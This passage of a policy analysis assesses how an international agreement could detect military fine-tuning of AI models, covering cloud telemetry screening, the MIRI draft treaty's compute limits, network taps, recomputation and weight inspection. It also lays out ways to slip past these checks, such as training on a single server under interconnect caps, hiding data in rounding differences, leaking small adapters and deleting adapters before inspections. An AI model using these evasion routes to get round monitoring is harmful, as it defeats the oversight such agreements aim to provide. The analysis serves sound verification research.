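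After the content check, 34 reviewers could spend four hours on each of the 1,273 remaining flags. Getting permission to read the data then replaces staff time as the main difficulty.

### What banks' experience suggests

Heim and colleagues use bank screening as a model for cloud companies. Banks have screened their customers for decades under rules against money laundering. Software flags unusual transactions, employees review the alerts, and the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities if it can't explain a transaction. The US Treasury's financial-crime office, FinCEN, received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023.

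*Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, covers the earlier stages. The institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so about 4% of alerts led to a report. At the median institution, about 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly one inquiry for every 600 alerts. The institutions employed more than 14,000 people on this and related compliance work. In Europe, about 10% of reports led to further investigation, according to Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017).

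The American figures come from an industry that wants lighter rules. They understate how useful the reports are, because police can search the reports for a name they already have without contacting the bank.

Even so, the comparison is discouraging for a monitor that relies on telemetry. One forbidden run in 12,800 flags is about twenty times worse than one inquiry in 600 alerts, though an inquiry is a much weaker result than a confirmed violation. Bank employees also have better evidence, since they can see the amounts, the other party and years of account history. With the content check, the rate would be one in 140, which is better than the banks' rate, so false alarms alone wouldn't make such a system unworkable.

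Banks' experience also suggests that the number of reports could grow. A bank risks a heavy fine if it fails to report a criminal but usually pays no penalty for an unnecessary report, so it has reason to report doubtful cases. A cloud company under a similar duty might forward every job that looked like training for the authorities to assess. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators and providers to want different settings for the classifier. A regulator looking for secret training would accept more false positives to avoid missing a run, while a provider would prefer a higher threshold so that fewer customers are flagged.

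### Monitoring fewer customers, sites or models

Supporters of monitoring can reply that nobody needs to screen a million jobs, because an agreement could focus on a few actors. The November 2026 export rule similarly focuses on companies headquartered in certain countries.

Suppose intelligence agencies list customers who account for 1% of all jobs and half of the forbidden runs. The monitor then checks their 10,000 jobs, which include 1,000 adaptation runs, five of them forbidden. The classifier flags about 1,260 jobs, of which one in 260 is a forbidden run. About 17 flags remain after the content check, including four or five forbidden runs. At four hours per case, one investigator could handle them in half a month.

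The improvement comes entirely from the list. Customers on it account for half of the forbidden runs but only 1% of the jobs, so the odds improve by a factor of 50. A list no better than a random sample would leave the odds at one in 12,800 and catch almost none of the forbidden runs. The monitor also misses the five forbidden runs by customers who aren't on the list. Someone who knows about the list can rent servers under another name, as the distillers of Claude allegedly did with thousands of false accounts.

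Monitoring could also be confined to sites where all training is forbidden. If a data center that has agreed only to run models handles 10,000 jobs in a month, and one is secret training, the classifier flags about 307 jobs, and one flag in 310 is the violation. Since no training at the site is lawful, all the other flags are errors, and a better classifier would help a great deal. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one flag in 11 would be the violation. But this works only for customers who can do their fine-tuning elsewhere, and a violator could also move its training to another site.

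A monitor could also watch only adaptations of the most capable base models. These seem to be a small share of all adaptations. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with more than 100 billion parameters account for 1% of downloads, and those with fewer than 1 billion account for 83%. If large models also accounted for 1% of adaptation runs, a monitor who could identify those runs would need to check 1,000 a month instead of 100,000. If all ten forbidden runs used large models, they would make up one in 100 of the runs left to check, even before anyone read the data.

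Download counts, however, are a poor guide to how much training happens, because automated systems download some small models millions of times. A monitor would also have to know which model each customer had loaded, and billing records don't show this. The assumption about the ten forbidden runs is the weakest part of the example. Someone who wants a model for one narrow military task may be satisfied with 14 billion parameters, and a rule that applied only to large models would give them another reason to choose a small one.

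## Proposals for what verification could check instead

Monitoring fewer customers reduces false alarms, but the monitor still has to distinguish a forbidden run from lawful ones that look the same. Several proposals try to avoid this problem. An agreement could bring nearly all chips into inspected sites, or make owners account for everything their chips produce. Inspectors could also examine finished models or rely on information from people who know about a project. Another option is to keep violators from getting the best base models.

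### Bringing nearly all chips under inspection

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the MIRI draft treaty that earlier sections used for comparison. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead it.

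The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For post-training the limit is 10^23 FLOP, and any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training. A run above 10^22 FLOP needs advance approval. The developer must show the treaty's staff all the code and training data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval or oversight.

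A second set of limits applies to chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, must be in a declared facility. Inspectors there could use cameras, power meters and reruns of declared work. Two eight-GPU H100 servers in one building would be within the limit, but adding a third would exceed it.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. At the slower speed used in the earlier examples, those times would be 18 days and five years. The table applies the treaty's compute limits to runs discussed earlier. The DeepSeek figures are estimates from reported GPU-hours, with a lower chip speed for R1-Zero because it was trained with reinforcement learning.

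| Run | FLOP | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter model, 100 million tokens | 8 × 10^18 | No approval needed |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong distillation | 9 × 10^18 | No approval needed |
| Kimi K3, 100 million tokens | 6 × 10^19 | No approval needed |
| DeepSeek-V3, all post-training | Up to 6 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| One pass over the Claude answers attributed to Moonshot | 0.7–1.6 × 10^22 | Close to the approval threshold |
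| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 2–7 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
| Cursor's part of Composer 2 | 0.9–1.8 × 10^25 | Banned |

The 13-billion-parameter example uses less than a thousandth of the compute that requires approval and fits on one unregistered server. The memory limit catches some larger models. AMD's eight-GPU server, which can run Kimi K3, has more than 2 TB of accelerator memory and the computing power of about 20 H100s, so it would have to be in a declared facility. But the treaty doesn't count ordinary RAM, so the setup for training Kimi K2.5 on two gaming cards and 2 TB of RAM would stay far below both limits.

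Someone who owns one or two servers would therefore remain outside the system. Most rented servers and hosted services would be in inspected facilities, but inspectors would have no violation to report, because small runs are legal there too. A separate ban on military fine-tuning would need its own checks.

Scher and colleagues deliberately left out small runs. They write that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless, and that few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They also expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. They suggest the chip limit could fall to eight H100s if necessary. If the rule still covered only clusters above the limit, a single eight-GPU server would remain exempt.

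Koopmanschap and Barten think inspections inside declared facilities would still work under a lower limit, because inspectors monitor each chip and can cut the power as a last resort. The cost would rise with the number of sites. The limit would also have to keep falling as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one H100 within three years to provide the same protection. They would rather restrict research into more efficient training than monitor home computers, because they consider such monitoring morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Restricting research might preserve a limit on frontier models, but fine-tuning methods that need little compute are already public.

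The treaty also allows less intrusive inspections at sites sensitive for national security, with more automation and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. Military fine-tuning is most likely to happen at these sites.

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras with existing technology. Scher and colleagues expect on-chip monitoring that can withstand a capable state to take another two to five years. They also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

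### Capping traffic between servers

The draft treaty would let inspectors limit how fast chips exchange data, so that a cluster could run models but not train large ones. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small version of this setup with two servers, each with two A100s. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model across both servers produced about 1 GB of traffic per second. Running a model produced about 10 kB per second on average, 100,000 times less. They concluded that a cap of 1 MB per second would prevent the training run from finishing in a reasonable time.

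They also tried a training method that lets each server work alone for 500 steps before exchanging results. This reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, which they still considered detectable. But it also showed that each server could train the model by itself. Their ordinary fine-tuning run lasted only 400 steps, so one server could have finished it before the first exchange, without producing any training traffic for the cap to limit.

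### Recording and recomputing a cluster's work

A more ambitious design would record the data itself. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (MIRI, June 2026) describes how rival countries could do this without revealing their secrets.

Devices called network taps would copy all traffic between a cluster and the outside world. They would turn the copies into hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data, and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would keep the data and a list of the jobs it claims to have run.

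The verifier could later choose hashes at random and require the operator to load the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the data center. The operator would trust some of these computers, the verifier would trust others, and the rest would belong to a third party. Each group of computers would rerun the declared work and compare its answer with the others'. The computers would release a result only if the answers matched, and that result would normally reveal little more than whether the sample had passed.

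If the operator secretly fine-tunes an approved model and serves customers with the new version, rerunning the original model would not reproduce the answers. If the operator instead sends the new weights out of the building, that traffic won't match any declared job. The claims that network taps could help verify, according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, therefore include that the operator uses only approved models and does no unreported training.

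In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device to do the recording. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier, so the operator can check that only hashes leave the site. The device also evens out the timing of messages and overwrites unused fields in them, since the operator could hide information in either.

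Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data center's outside connections would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment, but this device was still only a design in June 2026. Cankaya and colleagues had tested parts of it in a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second.

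Rerunning the work is also difficult because computers round numbers as they add them, so the same calculation can give slightly different results if the order of the additions changes. An operator could hide data in these differences or use them to excuse a failed check. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that a verifier can reproduce ordinary model use exactly if the operator records a few details, such as the chip type and the number of requests processed together. The checks would need only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors. The demonstration used a 4-billion-parameter model, and extending the method to every model, training job and software update at a large site would take much more work.

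### Whether a small run would stand out

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to rule out large training runs without making developers reveal confidential information. Ordinary use of a model consists of many separate jobs. Each answer depends on the approved weights and a fairly short input, and takes limited computation. Frontier training can't be divided this way, because each step builds on all previous ones. If operators had to show that every output came from a small, separate job, a frontier run would far exceed the data and compute permitted for one job.

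The margin is much smaller for fine-tuning. Suppose a single job is limited to a million tokens of data, about 2 MB of text, and the compute a 13-billion-parameter model uses to process them, about 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP. The table compares that limit with full training runs on the same model.

| Training data | Data, relative to the limit | Compute, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 1 million times | 3 million times |
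| 100 million tokens | 100 times | 300 times |
| 1,000 examples of 512 tokens | Half | 1.5 times |

With LoRA, the last run would need almost exactly the permitted compute, so a limit on data and compute that easily exposes frontier training can miss a small adapter.

The operator would still have to get the adapter out of the cluster or use it there without detection. A rank-16 adapter for this model takes up roughly 200 MB, which is far more than the text of an answer but tiny compared with the models that the recording system aims to protect. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep hidden channels such as radio signals and power lines below kilobits per second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, small rounding differences in a model's answers could conceal up to 40 megabits per second at a site with 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity. Exact recomputation could largely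 eliminate this channel.

| Stolen file | Size | Time at 1 kilobit per second | Time at 40 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1 TB | 250 years | 2.3 days |
| Fully fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model | 26 GB | 6.6 years | 87 minutes |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 200 MB | 19 days | 40 seconds |
| Adapter, rank 1 | 13 MB | 28 hours | 2.5 seconds |

Rank 1 is the smallest possible adapter size, and it was enough for the mathematics training that Thinking Machines tested. A leak too small to matter much for a frontier model could therefore be large enough for a useful adapter.

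Smaller violations also take more random checks to catch, as with Shavit's chip inspections. With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1% of the records. If the number of false records is proportional to GPU time, the 13-billion-parameter run would account for about 0.09% of a month's records on one eight-GPU server. The verifier would need about 3,200 checks for the same chance of catching it. For the same run in a data center with 100,000 GPUs, the verifier would need about 40 million.

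That may be possible, since Cankaya wants the system to screen millions of workloads a day. But the calculation is optimistic, because a run that sends little data out of the cluster leaves few records to check. Cankaya lists the scale at which hidden training would matter as an open question.

To catch a run that leaves no traffic, Cankaya suggests occasionally filling a cluster's memory with random data to erase anything undeclared. This would take tens of minutes for the fast memory and hours for the storage drives. The first experiments are at an early stage. The overwriting would destroy an adapter still in the cluster, but not one the operator had already sent out.

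If the rules allowed some fine-tuning, the isolated computers could also examine the training data. Cankaya suggests having AI inspectors read it and report only whether it complies. The inspectors could distinguish the radiology reports from the artillery manuals without showing either to a foreign government. But they would have to handle ambiguous data and text written to mislead them, and Cankaya considers their reliability an unsolved problem.

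These methods could work in a data center under inspection and at cloud companies that agreed to install the equipment. They require guards, sensors and control of every cable, so they would not detect someone training a model on their own server.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a simpler check for hosted fine-tuning. The provider records the job in blocks, and the customer reruns selected blocks in a protected computing environment to confirm that the provider did the work correctly. A regulator could perhaps use similar records to check a declared job, but the records wouldn't reveal an undeclared job or show whether a correctly performed job had a forbidden purpose.

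### Whistleblowers, interviews and published documents

People who work on a project can reveal its purpose even when no machine records it. An engineer who fine-tuned a model on artillery manuals knows what it is for, and so do the officers who ordered it. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs and staff interviews among their six ways of verifying an agreement, noting that both are relatively simple and have precedents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes both as likely to be effective for a wide range of claims. Unlike most of the technical proposals, whistleblower programs and interviews don't need years of development.

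Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well people can lie. Whistleblowers are less likely to expose small projects. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. Someone would almost certainly report it if 1,000 people knew, but the chance would be only about 5% if five did. If soldiers use a model, many more people will eventually know about it than the team that trained it, so a leak becomes more likely after training is over.

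The best-known military adaptation of an open-weight model came to light through a published paper. In November 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to create ChatBIT, a tool intended to help with military intelligence and operational decisions. Meta's license prohibited military use, and the company said the Chinese army's use was unauthorized, but it had no practical way to take back the weights.

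The researchers behind ChatBIT used about 100,000 military dialogue records. If these averaged 1,000 tokens each, one pass over them would total 100 million tokens, as in the example of the 13-billion-parameter model, and would take about 40 minutes on one eight-GPU server. Reuters learned of the project from a paper the researchers had written that June. Chip and cloud monitoring played no part in the discovery. The paper didn't show whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

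Documents have revealed newer cases too. In October 2025, Reuters reported that a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. Tenders can show what an army wants to buy, but not whether the supplier fine-tuned the model or delivered a working product. Published documents also revealed the US Army's experiments with fine-tuning and the military coding model trained on summaries from GPT-3.5.

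This evidence is useful in all four settings because it doesn't matter whose machine did the training, but it is biased toward projects that nobody tried very hard to hide. No treaty prohibited the work in the ChatBIT paper, and researchers would be less likely to publish results that could prove a violation. Procurement is somewhat harder to conceal when an army needs many outside suppliers, but a ministry that uses its own engineers and a downloaded model may have nothing to buy.

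### Examining the finished model

An agreement could also regulate the AI systems an army uses instead of monitoring their training. Inspectors would test the software in a drone or command center, or compare the model's weights with those of known models. The size and location of the training run would no longer matter, so the agreement could in principle cover even a model trained on a gaming computer.

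Inspectors who have a model's weights can easily compare them with the base model's. If someone used LoRA, subtracting the base model's weight matrix from the adapted one leaves only the adapter's contribution. At rank 16, this difference has at most 16 independent directions, while an ordinary 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can have 4,096. Full fine-tuning doesn't leave such a simple pattern, but the new weights often remain much closer to the base model's than an independently trained model's would be. Rounding can obscure the evidence, and someone could deliberately rearrange the weights to make the comparison harder.

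A match can show which base model someone started from and that its weights have changed since, but not who did the training, when, or on what data. Tests of the model's abilities can provide some of that information. The Joint Research Centre study discussed earlier proposed comparing two models' answers to the same questions. If the questions were about artillery, a large improvement over the base model would suggest military training.

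Outsiders can sometimes identify a base model without seeing any weights, as users of Composer 2 did when they identified its base as Kimi K2.5. A military system is much harder to examine, because its users are unlikely to publish its answers and its owner has no reason to provide a copy. Intelligence agencies might recover a copy from a captured drone, but only after the system was in use.

Governments would be reluctant to give foreign inspectors access to working military software. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with warheads. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system designed to analyze secret warhead measurements and show inspectors only whether the result is acceptable. Inspectors could apply the same principle to AI by running agreed tests on a model without seeing its weights.

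Inspectors would also need to know that they were testing the model the army actually used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists this among the main difficulties of testing another country's models, along with security and the limited quality of current tests. It suggests running approved code in a protected part of the chip, but warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a capable state. Registering the hash of every approved model and checking it on randomly chosen equipment would be a partial solution, since even a tiny change to the weights would produce a different hash. But an adapter is a small file, so soldiers could delete it before an inspection and load it again afterwards.

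Unlike methods of detecting training, inspecting the finished system could identify a model that was adapted for military work without any training. A sufficiently capable base model may need only a well-written prompt or a searchable collection of manuals to do such work. A rule about what the system does could cover this case, which a ban on fine-tuning would miss. Researchers can already compare weights and test models they have access to, but no AI agreement gives inspectors access to military models.

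### Keeping the most capable weights secure

If small runs are too hard to detect, an agreement could try to prevent some of them by limiting who receives the base model's weights, since a violator without the weights can't fine-tune the model on a private server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for keeping model weights inside secure data centers, where a monitor can watch how people use them. Thinking Machines similarly recommends offering hosted fine-tuning before releasing a model's weights.

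This does nothing about models people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement couldn't stop people from using released weights, so their treaty would try to prevent only large modifications. For a narrow military task, an older open model may be good enough. A government could also use a model from its own country's developers, even if other countries kept their models secret.

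Restricting weights would also affect the many lawful users of open models. A hospital that now fine-tunes a model on its own server would have to send patient data to an outside company or settle for an older model. Restricting only the most capable new models would limit the harm to ordinary users but leave violators free to adapt every model below the cutoff.
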